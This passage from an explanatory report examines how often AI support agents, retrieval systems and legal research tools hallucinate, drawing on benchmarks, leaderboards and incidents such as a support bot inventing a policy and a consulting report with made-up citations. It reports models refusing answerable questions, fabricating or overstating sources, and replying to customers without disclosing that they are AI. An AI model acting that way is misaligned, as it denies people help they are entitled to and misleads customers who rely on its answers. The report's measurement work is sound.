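That result matters for agents because they can usually search again. In one example, a model was asked about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. It abstained after the first search, but later found a page about the Magma Cube and answered as if they were the same creature. Further searching may give a model more material for a wrong answer. The experiment can't isolate the cause, because the extra rounds changed the queries, the amount of text and the instructions at once. In a separate test on 11 models, fetching ten passages instead of five in a single search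 also lowered correct abstention, from 56.8% to 51.7%.

Background details also made models less likely to abstain correctly. Each question began with a short story about what the player was doing, and removing it raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4% in the ten models tested. Customers' emails often contain such details, and a search can match them to familiar pages that don't address the problem.

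The rise from 17.1% to 56.4% seems to contradict Joren and colleagues' finding that models abstained less once they had documents. But Joren and colleagues counted abstentions across all questions, including those the documents made answerable, whereas Thakur and colleagues counted them only where the answer was missing.

Larger models did not abstain correctly more often, and neither did newer ones. With one search, Google's Gemini 3 Flash abstained correctly 71.3% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini 70.3% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 13.0%. The tests did not include the most capable models of late 2026, so they can't show how often those models would invent an answer.

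Clear instructions can greatly reduce unsupported claims. The pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out* gave two models short reference texts that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. With one extra sentence instructing the models to use only the reference material and to say which parts it did not cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

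These results are much better than those for Minecraft, probably because the tasks differed. The pilot used short texts by one person and prohibited outside knowledge, whereas Thakur and colleagues let models draw on their training. A support agent should usually be prohibited from using outside knowledge too. If Sam had documents but no such rule, adding a one-sentence instruction might have prevented the incident.

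Even with the instruction, models in the pilot still made a less obvious error, which was to overstate what the source said. When a user asked whether bots were allowed, the source's "Many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "no". A stricter model judge found added claims of this general kind in 17% of the covered parts for Claude and 19% for Llama. These rates are rough because people and model judges often disagreed about such cases.

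Instructions to abstain also work poorly when a passage supplies a false answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, replaced the correct name, date or number in a passage with a wrong one and placed it among passages that did not contain the answer. Three small models, told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing but 41.6% when it was misleading. Setiawan then had each model answer again without documents and abstain if its two answers conflicted. This cut the 41.6% to 13.3% but also rejected many correct answers. The check relies on the model remembering the right answer, so it would rarely help with company policies.

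### When the agent abstains too often

An agent could avoid inventing policies by never answering, so a test of abstention also needs questions that the agent should answer. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered questions and passages to introduce flaws such as contradictions and missing facts. Some flaws were slight enough that a competent model should still answer. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones.

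Models trained to abstain show a similar pattern. Trust-Align 3B, which Thakur and colleagues included in their Minecraft tests, abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and its overall accuracy was 22.7%, down from the original model's 49.1%. Other models averaged 65.7% on the questions it declined, so those questions were not especially hard. The test did put Trust-Align at some disadvantage, because it was trained to use only what the documents state and the test also accepted answers from memory.

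A model can also have a high abstention rate because it often declines to answer, even when the answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on 194 scientific questions, with and without the correct answer available. When it was available, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing it raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. A company that tested its agent only on unanswerable emails could mistake frequent abstention for good judgement.

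Gemini 2.5 Flash offers a measured example of the trade-off, because Thakur and colleagues ran it with its reasoning step switched on and off.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one search | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 87.7% | 73.7% |
| Answerable questions attempted | 78.7% | 96.0% |
| Accuracy on all answerable questions | 56.8% | 69.7% |

Suppose a company receives 1,000 emails, 100 of which ask about something its documents don't cover, and the same rates apply. With reasoning off, the agent would correctly abstain on 14 more of those 100. It would also attempt about 156 fewer of the other 900, giving roughly 116 fewer right answers and 40 fewer wrong ones. Turning reasoning off would therefore prevent about 54 bad replies and lose about two right answers for each. That could be worthwhile if employees answer the emails the agent declines,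 but not if customers get no further help.

Another Google model, Gemma 4 31B, came close to the better figure on both measures. With reasoning off, it correctly abstained on 83.3% of unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of answerable ones. Switching models may therefore lose fewer right answers than making the current model more cautious.

A vague reply can help a customer as little as a refusal. *OpenAI Support Is an AI* (Albumentations, 2026) describes a customer's four rounds of emails with OpenAI's support about a missing benefit. By the customer's account, support repeated general terms, hedged with words such as "may" and "typically", and never checked the customer's records or passed the case to a person. The customer inferred from this that an AI system had written the replies. Cursor's support agent would have helped its customer more by saying that the documentation didn't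 explain the logouts and sending the report to someone who could investigate.

### Telling customers that AI wrote the reply

Cursor's customers complained about both the policy and the human name on an automated email. Goldman quotes Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, who wrote that "users hate being tricked by a machine posing as a human". The lack of a label identifying the email as automated probably made the false policy more convincing, since readers thought an employee had confirmed it. With a label, some might have asked for a second opinion before cancelling.

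We can't know how many would have done so. Air Canada's customer knew he was using a chatbot and relied on its answer anyway. A label also doesn't show which sentence is false or what the true explanation is.

Companies differ in how openly they use AI for support. According to Understanding AI's *Why Substack launched a support chatbot*, a journalist asked "Lily" at the publishing platform Substack whether AI was helping to write its very fast emails, and "Lily" declined to disclose details of the technology. Thunderbird, which makes email software, promises to mark automated suggestions clearly, provide a route to human support and use assistants that "will not pretend to be human".

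Disclosure has been a legal duty in the European Union since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply. A late amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it left the transparency duties in force with one narrow exception. According to SAIG, the exception gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. These marks let software detect AI content, which is separate from telling a customer who or what is replying.

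Article 50 requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. Houthoff's *AI Act* gives customer service chatbots as an example of a system this duty can cover even if it is not high-risk. An unlabelled email like Sam's, sent automatically to a customer in the EU today, would probably breach the duty. It is less clear whether the duty applies when an employee reads, edits and sends an AI draft, because the customer is then dealing with a person.

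US rules on disclosing AI use vary by state. Robylon, a company that sells AI support software, notes that Utah has required disclosure of generative AI in commercial interactions since May 2024, while California's chatbot law SB 243 excludes customer service bots. It also warns that disclosure does not remove liability for a wrong refund policy. Sam's email could have complied with disclosure rules and still misinformed the customer.

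## Summaries and answers from a supplied document: measured error rates

Cursor's support bot probably had no document that answered the customer's question. The task is easier when the prompt already contains the right document and the model only has to summarise it or answer from it. Even then, published error rates range from under 1% to well over 10%, sometimes for the same model. The rate depends heavily on the documents, the kind of text the model has to write, and what the researchers count as an error.

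### Vectara's leaderboard

Many of the error rates people cite come from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software and tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Since 2023 it has published a leaderboard that ranks language models by how often they add unsupported content when summarising a passage.

Vectara gives each model a passage and tells it to write a summary using only the information in that passage. It then runs the passage and the summary through HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), a detector it trained for this purpose. HHEM gives the whole summary one score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The published figure is the share of summaries counted as hallucinations, which makes it a response-level rate.

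Vectara tests summaries because a RAG answer is in effect a summary of the search results, as it explains in *Cut the Bull Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. A model's accuracy at summarising should therefore indicate how it would do "when provided with accurate search results". But a test that supplies the right passage leaves out the many errors that Leung and colleagues traced to splitting documents and searching them.

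The original collection had 1,000 short documents, mostly news. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* gave hallucination rates for the 831 documents that every model had summarised. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%, OpenAI's o3-mini 0.8% and GPT-5 1.4%, the last two at their high reasoning settings. Falcon 7B had the highest rate, 29.9%. The difference between 0.7% and 1.4% is only about six summaries. Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, came fifth with 0.9%, and Vectara also sells the detector it used to grade its own model and its competitors'.

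### Harder documents, higher rates

By November 2025 the top models' scores were so close that Vectara replaced the collection. The new one has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are simple, such as a news article on panic attacks, and the rest are difficult, such as a reference manual that explains how a device's pins determine how it starts up.

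| Model | Short passages, August 2025 | New articles, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not yet released | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's hallucination rate barely changed, and it ranked first in the new ranking. GPT-5's rate at least doubled, and rose sevenfold or more if Vectara used the high setting both times, which the announcement does not specify. A company that had chosen GPT-5 over Flash-Lite for its 1.4% rate would have found that Flash-Lite did better on longer and more technical material.

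The new documents probably account for much of the rise. Within the new collection, error rates were consistently higher for difficult articles than for simple ones, and generally higher for longer articles than for shorter ones. Vectara also changed the prompt, which now tells the model not to infer anything, limits the summary to 20% of the original's length, and provides a sentence the model can use to decline. These stricter instructions should lower the rate if they have any effect. The detector, HHEM, could also have contributed to the rise, because it may raise more false alarms on long technical texts, and the announcement reports no human check of its results on these articles.

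Which collection better fits a company depends on its documents. A help article on resetting a password resembles the short passages, while an insurance policy or a supplier contract is closer to the new articles.

### How accurate is the detector?

Changing the detector can change the measured rates even if the summaries stay the same. In November 2023, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, using an earlier version of HHEM, gave GPT-4 a rate of 3.0% and Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, 5.6%. By August 2025, with HHEM-2.1, the rates were 1.8% and 11.3%. Each model's average summary length is the same in both tables (81.1 words for GPT-4 and 119.9 for Llama 2 7B), which suggests that Vectara rescored the same summaries. If so, the new detector alone increased the ratio of Llama 2 7B's rate to GPT-4's from about 1.9 to 6.3.

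Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared several hallucination detectors with human labels on four sets of summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of summaries with hallucinations that a detector catches and the share without them that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. The open version of HHEM-2.1 averaged 65.8% when it scored whole summaries, and the best detector, GPT-4o with a suitable prompt, averaged 77.4%. Most of the researchers worked at Vectara, which develops HHEM, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

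When a detector is this inaccurate, a published rate of 1% doesn't establish that 1% of the summaries contain errors. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people label summaries from Vectara's own leaderboard, choosing passages on which automatic detectors disagreed. The annotators found a clear, unwelcome error in 39.3% of GPT-4o's summaries, or about two dozen. Those alone would make up about 2.4% of a collection of 1,000 documents, yet the leaderboard gives GPT-4o an error rate of 1.5% for the whole collection. The leaderboard's figure is therefore probably too low, although one annotator's verdict could be enough to count a summary as wrong.

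### Additions that readers may not mind

People also disagree about what an error is. Bao and colleagues treat true but unsupported additions as hallucinations, but not as equally bad ones, so they gave their annotators four labels:

- **Consistent:** the passage supports everything in the summary.
- **Benign:** the summary adds something that is clearly not in the passage, but that common knowledge or logic supports and a reader would accept. The passage has "President Biden" and the summary has "Joe Biden".
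- **Questionable:** people could reasonably differ. A train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late becomes "almost 3 hours" late.
- **Unwanted:** the summary contradicts the passage or adds something with no basis. "I ordered a pizza" becomes "The pizza is yummy."

The difference between benign and unwanted can be small. In two of the published examples, the summary added a fact that many readers would supply without noticing, but the labels differed. One passage mentioned *Finding Dory* and its director without calling it a film. The summary called it one, and the label was benign. Another passage reported 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries as of 22 February 2020. The summary described them as cases of "the disease", and the label was unwanted because the passage did not specify a disease.

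Most of the 11 annotators specialised in detecting hallucinations. They labelled the summaries independently, then discussed their disagreements. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Alpha was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round. After discussion, it reached 0.748 for the "consistent" and "unwanted" labels, but only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and "benign" counted as "consistent".

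The choice of which additions to count can change a model's rate and rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 49.2% when only unwanted additions were counted, 62.3% with questionable ones included, and 83.6% with benign ones as well. It fell from fourth of ten models to joint seventh because it added more benign background than most. These rates are all high because the test passages were contested, and the rates don't estimate how often the models err on ordinary text.

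A lenient count, which excludes additions judged benign, seems reasonable for an internal news summary, where adding a minister's first name does no harm. It is riskier for replies about a company's own rules, because an annotator who doesn't know a shop's return policy might well label as benign a return window that the model took from other shops' policies.

Some of the passages were deliberately misleading. One put a sentence about "Hourglass", a song by the duo Disclosure, next to one about *Hourglass*, an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album. A support agent could similarly confuse two products or customers with similar names if its search returned both.

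### Rates by type of writing

Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, a model judge that uses examples to get closer to human judgement. Before grading a summary, the judge (o3-mini at its high reasoning setting) receives other models' summaries of the same article, with human annotators' marks on each unsupported phrase and the label they chose. It then decides whether the new summary contains a hallucination.

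On FaithBench, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The same model without the examples reached at most 68.8%. FaithJudge did less well on borderline cases, flagging 34 of 84 benign summaries and 38 of 67 questionable ones. When the researchers treated all the borderline summaries as errors, its balanced accuracy was 77.6%. Its ranking of the ten models in FaithBench was also closer to the annotators' ranking, with six pairs in the wrong order, compared with 16 for the HHEM leaderboard.

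The method needs human labels for other summaries of the same article, so a company could not use it to check a reply to a new email. The company could use it to compare models on a fixed set of its own documents, once people had labelled some answers for each document.

Tamber and colleagues also applied FaithJudge to RAGTruth, a collection of human-labelled model responses that Niu and colleagues published in 2024. The responses come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four smaller models, on three tasks that resemble customer service work. The models summarised articles, much as an agent would summarise a case, and answered questions from passages, much as an agent would reply from a help page. They also wrote overviews of businesses from Yelp data, which comes as labelled fields in JSON, much like an order or account record.

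| Model | Summarising | Question answering | Writing from structured data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7% | 0.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.7% | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.7% | 9.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 12.2% | 51.3% |
| All 12 models tested | 10.0% | 6.1% | 18.7% |

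Overall, the 12 models made errors about three times as often when writing from structured data as when answering questions, though three of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on structured data than on summaries. Error rates also varied most on structured data, from 4.0% to 51.3%, so the choice of model matters most for messages that draw on account records. Vectara's assumption that summaries can stand in for answers seems only roughly right, since the same model can have quite different error rates on the two.

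Progress since the models that Niu and colleagues studied has been uneven. GPT-4o did no better overall than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4.5 improved mainly on structured data. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a single error in 139 answers to questions, but its error rate on summaries was slightly higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The differences on summaries amount to only a few items, because each task had at most 150.

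Tamber and colleagues dropped every source on which no original model had made an error, so all these rates are higher than ordinary documents would produce. The filter may also have narrowed the differences between tasks. If question answering caused the fewest errors to begin with, it would have lost the most sources and kept only its hardest.

The measured hallucination rate also depends on which model acts as judge, even with the same labelled examples. The researchers had three models grade the same 511 responses by o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash found hallucinations in 29 (5.7%), o3-mini itself in 64 (12.5%) and Llama 4 Maverick in 94 (18.4%). All three judges found the most errors in Llama 4 Maverick's own responses, but two ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash ahead of o3-mini and the third reversed that order. Rankings seem fairly reliable for models with very different error rates.

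### Do reasoning models do worse?

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have a reputation for unfaithful summaries. Some of the early evidence came from Vectara's tests on short passages. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built on. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview had a rate of 16.1%, compared with 3.0% for the company's Qwen2.5-32B. In November 2025, Vectara reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and other "thinking" models all exceeded 10% on the new articles.

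Other rows in the August table show little or no increase in error rates with reasoning. GPT-5 had a rate of 1.4% with high reasoning and 4.9% with minimal reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 4.5% with its thinking mode on and 4.4% with it off. Later versions of the two DeepSeek models had similar rates, 7.7% for R1 and 8.0% for V3. The GPT-5 and Claude comparisons are more informative because they change only the reasoning setting, whereas R1 and V3 also differ in their training. Reasoning by itself therefore does not seem to cause the higher error rates on short passages.

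Reasoning might still raise the hallucination rate on long and difficult articles. In its announcement, Vectara doesn't compare the same model with reasoning on and off or propose a cause. One plausible cause is that a reasoning model draws conclusions as it works through a text and then includes them in the summary, despite being instructed not to infer. Many such additions would be benign in FaithBench's sense, and HHEM's single score can't separate them from harmful ones. This explanation would fit the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly less often with reasoning on. Testing it properly would require labeling summaries that one model wrote of the same long articles with reasoning on and off.

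These measurements all predate the models of 2026, so they can't show whether the newest reasoning models still have the problem. In one test of 2026 models, some had very low hallucination rates at high reasoning settings, but the test supplied no documents and calculated the rate differently.

### A hallucination rate with a different denominator

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. One requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models get no documents or search tools, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident. A model judge marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

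The hallucination rate is then

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to those questions instead of declining or answering in part, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, which is about 49 out of 61 for every 100 questions asked. The same responses give a rate of 49% if the denominator is all the questions, and 56% (49 out of 88) if it is only the questions the model fully answered, rightly or wrongly.

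The table shows the same calculation for two more models. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which dropped questions that had become too easy, so that row is not strictly comparable with the others.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39 | 16 | 79 |
| Incorrect | 49 | 22 | 12 |
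| Partial or not attempted | 12 | 62 | 9 |
| "Hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience | 81% | 26% | about 57% |
| Incorrect, as a share of all questions | 49% | 22% | 12% |
| Incorrect, as a share of correct and incorrect answers | 56% | 58% | 13% |

Haiku's hallucination rate is 26% and GPT-5's is 81%, but more than half of the answers each model gave were wrong. Haiku's rate is low because it declined most questions. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and it gives a wrong answer to only about one question in eight. Its hallucination rate is still about 57%, because the rate is calculated only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and Fable 5.2 has few of those.

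Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates on the current version, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, but it can reach 8% by declining to answer nearly all the other questions. A support team that chose its agent by this measure could end up with one that passes most emails to staff.

The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. A newsletter article, *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, wrongly describes it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The article reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which add up to more than 100% and so can't both be shares of the same total. With the correct formula, the model answered about 40% of all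 questions incorrectly (88% of the remaining 46%), which fits its reported net score of 13.

Refusals also make it hard to compare tests that do supply documents. Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate and reports them separately as an answer rate, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining the hardest articles. To limit this, Vectara's list of the 25 best models in November 2025 included only those that had summarised at least 95% of the articles. FaithJudge counts an invalid response, such as a failure to produce a meaningful summary, as a hallucination. The same refusal could therefore lower a model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, be excluded from its rate on Vectara's leaderboard, and raise its rate on FaithJudge.

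## Legal research tools and a consulting report: citations that do not support the text

A legal research tool has to find the right document before answering from it, and it adds citations so that lawyers can check the answer. Those citations can also be wrong, and a wrong citation makes a false answer look more reliable.

In 2023 and early 2024, companies selling legal research tools claimed that retrieval had largely solved the problem of hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. Neither company had published clear evidence for its claim when Magesh, Surani and colleagues ran the first systematic test of their products, reported in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024).

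### The Stanford test

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, put together 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024. Registering them before testing the tools prevented the team from later choosing only the questions that the tools got wrong.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | A practice question for the bar exam |
| Tied to a jurisdiction or time | 70 | Whether employers under one regional appeals court must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
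| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a 1994 decision |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, which it can't |

The team pasted each question into the tools by hand and graded the answers. An answer was *incorrect* if it contained any false information. A correct answer was *misgrounded* if it cited a source that did not support a key claim or did not apply to the question. For example, a correct answer about the right to same-sex marriage would be misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, as support. Incorrect and misgrounded answers both counted as hallucinations. Refusals, and correct answers that cited nothing for their key claims, counted as incomplete.

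This standard requires more than that the retrieved documents support the draft. If the search returned a decision from the wrong state and the tool quoted it accurately, the answer was still misgrounded. The standard is also much stricter than LexisNexis's promise, which seems to have meant only that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep that promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

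The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated on more than one in six questions. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of how-to guides, was not meant for researching case law. "Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research is the right tool for this work," a spokesperson said in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. The researchers replied that the company had turned down three requests for access to that tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers tested the tool on the same questions in late May. AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

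| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI on the overall hallucination rate only because it so often gave no complete answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each one had more claims that could be wrong.

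All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 working without documents. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of retrieval, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which encourages guessing.

Thomson Reuters also disputed the results for the right tool. Its head of Westlaw product management said in an article reposted by Practice Source that internal testing had shown about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Both figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and say that their rate does not estimate how often the tools err in everyday use. But outsiders can't check the internal testing, and lawyers probably need a research tool most for difficult questions.

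Hallucination rates were slightly higher for questions tied to a jurisdiction or time, but they were also high for general research. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises. For example, Lexis+ AI correctly replied that negligence does not violate due process and cited cases that support this. The grading slightly raised accuracy on these questions, because only here did a refusal count as correct if it mentioned finding no relevant sources.

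### Similar wording, wrong law

A legal passage can closely match the question and still not apply, because it comes from another state, a lower court or a time before the rule changed.

When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. When they asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved guidance on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The answer depended on the law of negligence, which the tool would have had to identify as the legal issue before it could search well.

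Overruled cases stay in the collection, and later decisions still describe them. In 2022, the US Supreme Court overturned *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which had set the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws. In a trial question that the researchers left out of their results, Lexis+ AI still gave that standard as current law. It cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the old standard but has not been overturned. LexisNexis's case-status symbol marked *Reynolds* as sound, so checking the cited case's status would not have revealed the error.

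Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the answer first and then added citations, leaving out cases that Westlaw flags as no longer good law. This safeguard would have hidden the citations that lawyers most needed to check.

The tools also misstated sources that did apply. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the virtual world Second Life, but the source passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran Second Life. The tool also stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*.

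The researchers compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool listed as retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI and 20% of those by Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% for Lexis+ AI and 61% for Westlaw's tool. Some answers had more than one cause. Better search would probably help Lexis+ AI more, since Westlaw's tool often retrieved useful passages but misread them.

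### Tests since 2024

These results are for products from spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study does not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, which the article dates to August 2025.

In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI published *VLAIR* (2025), which compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. All four products outscored the lawyers, and LawSites (2025) reports that they finished within four points of one another. A press release from Alexi on Business Wire puts Alexi's accuracy at 80%, compared with 71% for the lawyers. The products did less well on questions that spanned several jurisdictions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

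Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing from the Vals benchmark. At least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withdraw after taking the test, the published scores will tend to make legal AI look better than it is.

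*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) avoided this problem by testing systems that researchers had built themselves. It analysed how eight combinations of search method and language model answered questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%.

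When GPT-5 used a keyword search to answer the GDPR questions, 1.5% of its claims were unsupported. Its answers averaged nearly 18 claims each, and 20.1% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. On the civil code, its answers averaged 7.5 claims, with 1.2% of claims unsupported and 8.3% of answers containing at least one. A firm that read only the claim-level rates would think the system was almost equally reliable on both bodies of law.

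False premises were a bigger problem than in the Stanford test. Das and colleagues tested six of the systems on 142 further questions written by a legal expert. On GDPR, all six made unsupported claims more often when the question had a false premise than when it was general research. For GPT-5 with keyword search, the rates were 30.8% and 15.6%. One false-premise question, from the main set, asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not. Part of the difference from the Stanford results may come from the scoring, since an answer that rejected the premise could still count as hallucinated if it included one unsupported detail.

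### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

In early 2026, Fan, Delsad and colleagues published *HalluHard*, a benchmark that tests whether citations support a model's claims over a conversation. They compiled 950 opening questions on law, medicine, academic research and coding, taking most of the legal ones from the Stanford set. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, and each prompt told the model being tested to cite sources for its claims.

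Outside coding, a model judge checked a sample of the cited claims in four steps:

1. It extracted each claim together with its citation.
2. It searched the web for evidence, opening full texts and PDFs where necessary.
3. It checked that the source existed and that the details in the citation, such as the year and page, were right.
4. It checked that the source fully supported the claim. Partial support was a failure.

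A claim counted as hallucinated if it failed either the third or the fourth step. In one example, a model correctly cited a real paper about a question set called SimpleQA but wrote that it covered "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper says the answers should not change over time. A reviewer who only confirmed that the paper existed would have missed the mistake.

| Model | Hallucination rate, all four fields | Hallucination rate, law | Wrong or missing source, research questions | Source doesn't support the claim, research questions |
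|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

On the research questions, web search removed most of the wrong or missing sources, but the sources still did not support many of the claims. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because models often couldn't open the PDFs they found. A paper's title and abstract are easy to find, so a model can cite the right paper without reading the relevant part. In law, search helped Opus but not GPT-5.2.

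These rates are not directly comparable with the Stanford figures, because they count claims instead of answers (except in coding) and come from questions designed to elicit obscure details. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right, but only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

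Hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, except in coding. A model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one, and some of its bad citations reappear. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without its thinking mode gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them (20.5%) in later ones. The other models listed repeated between 3.7% and 12.5%. A support agent that cites a non-existent policy in its first email could rely on it again in its third, and the customer may have acted on it by then. Checking only the newest draft against the earlier emails would make this worse, because the invented policy would appear to have a source.

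### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. According to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report*, the review appeared on 4 July 2025 and found widespread problems. The government paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for it.

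Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited academic papers that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Rudge alerted the media, and the Australian Financial Review first reported the errors, according to Cyber Daily's *Deloitte to refund government after using AI in $440k report*. Because he worked in the field the report covered, he could probably spot the false references more easily than a general reader.

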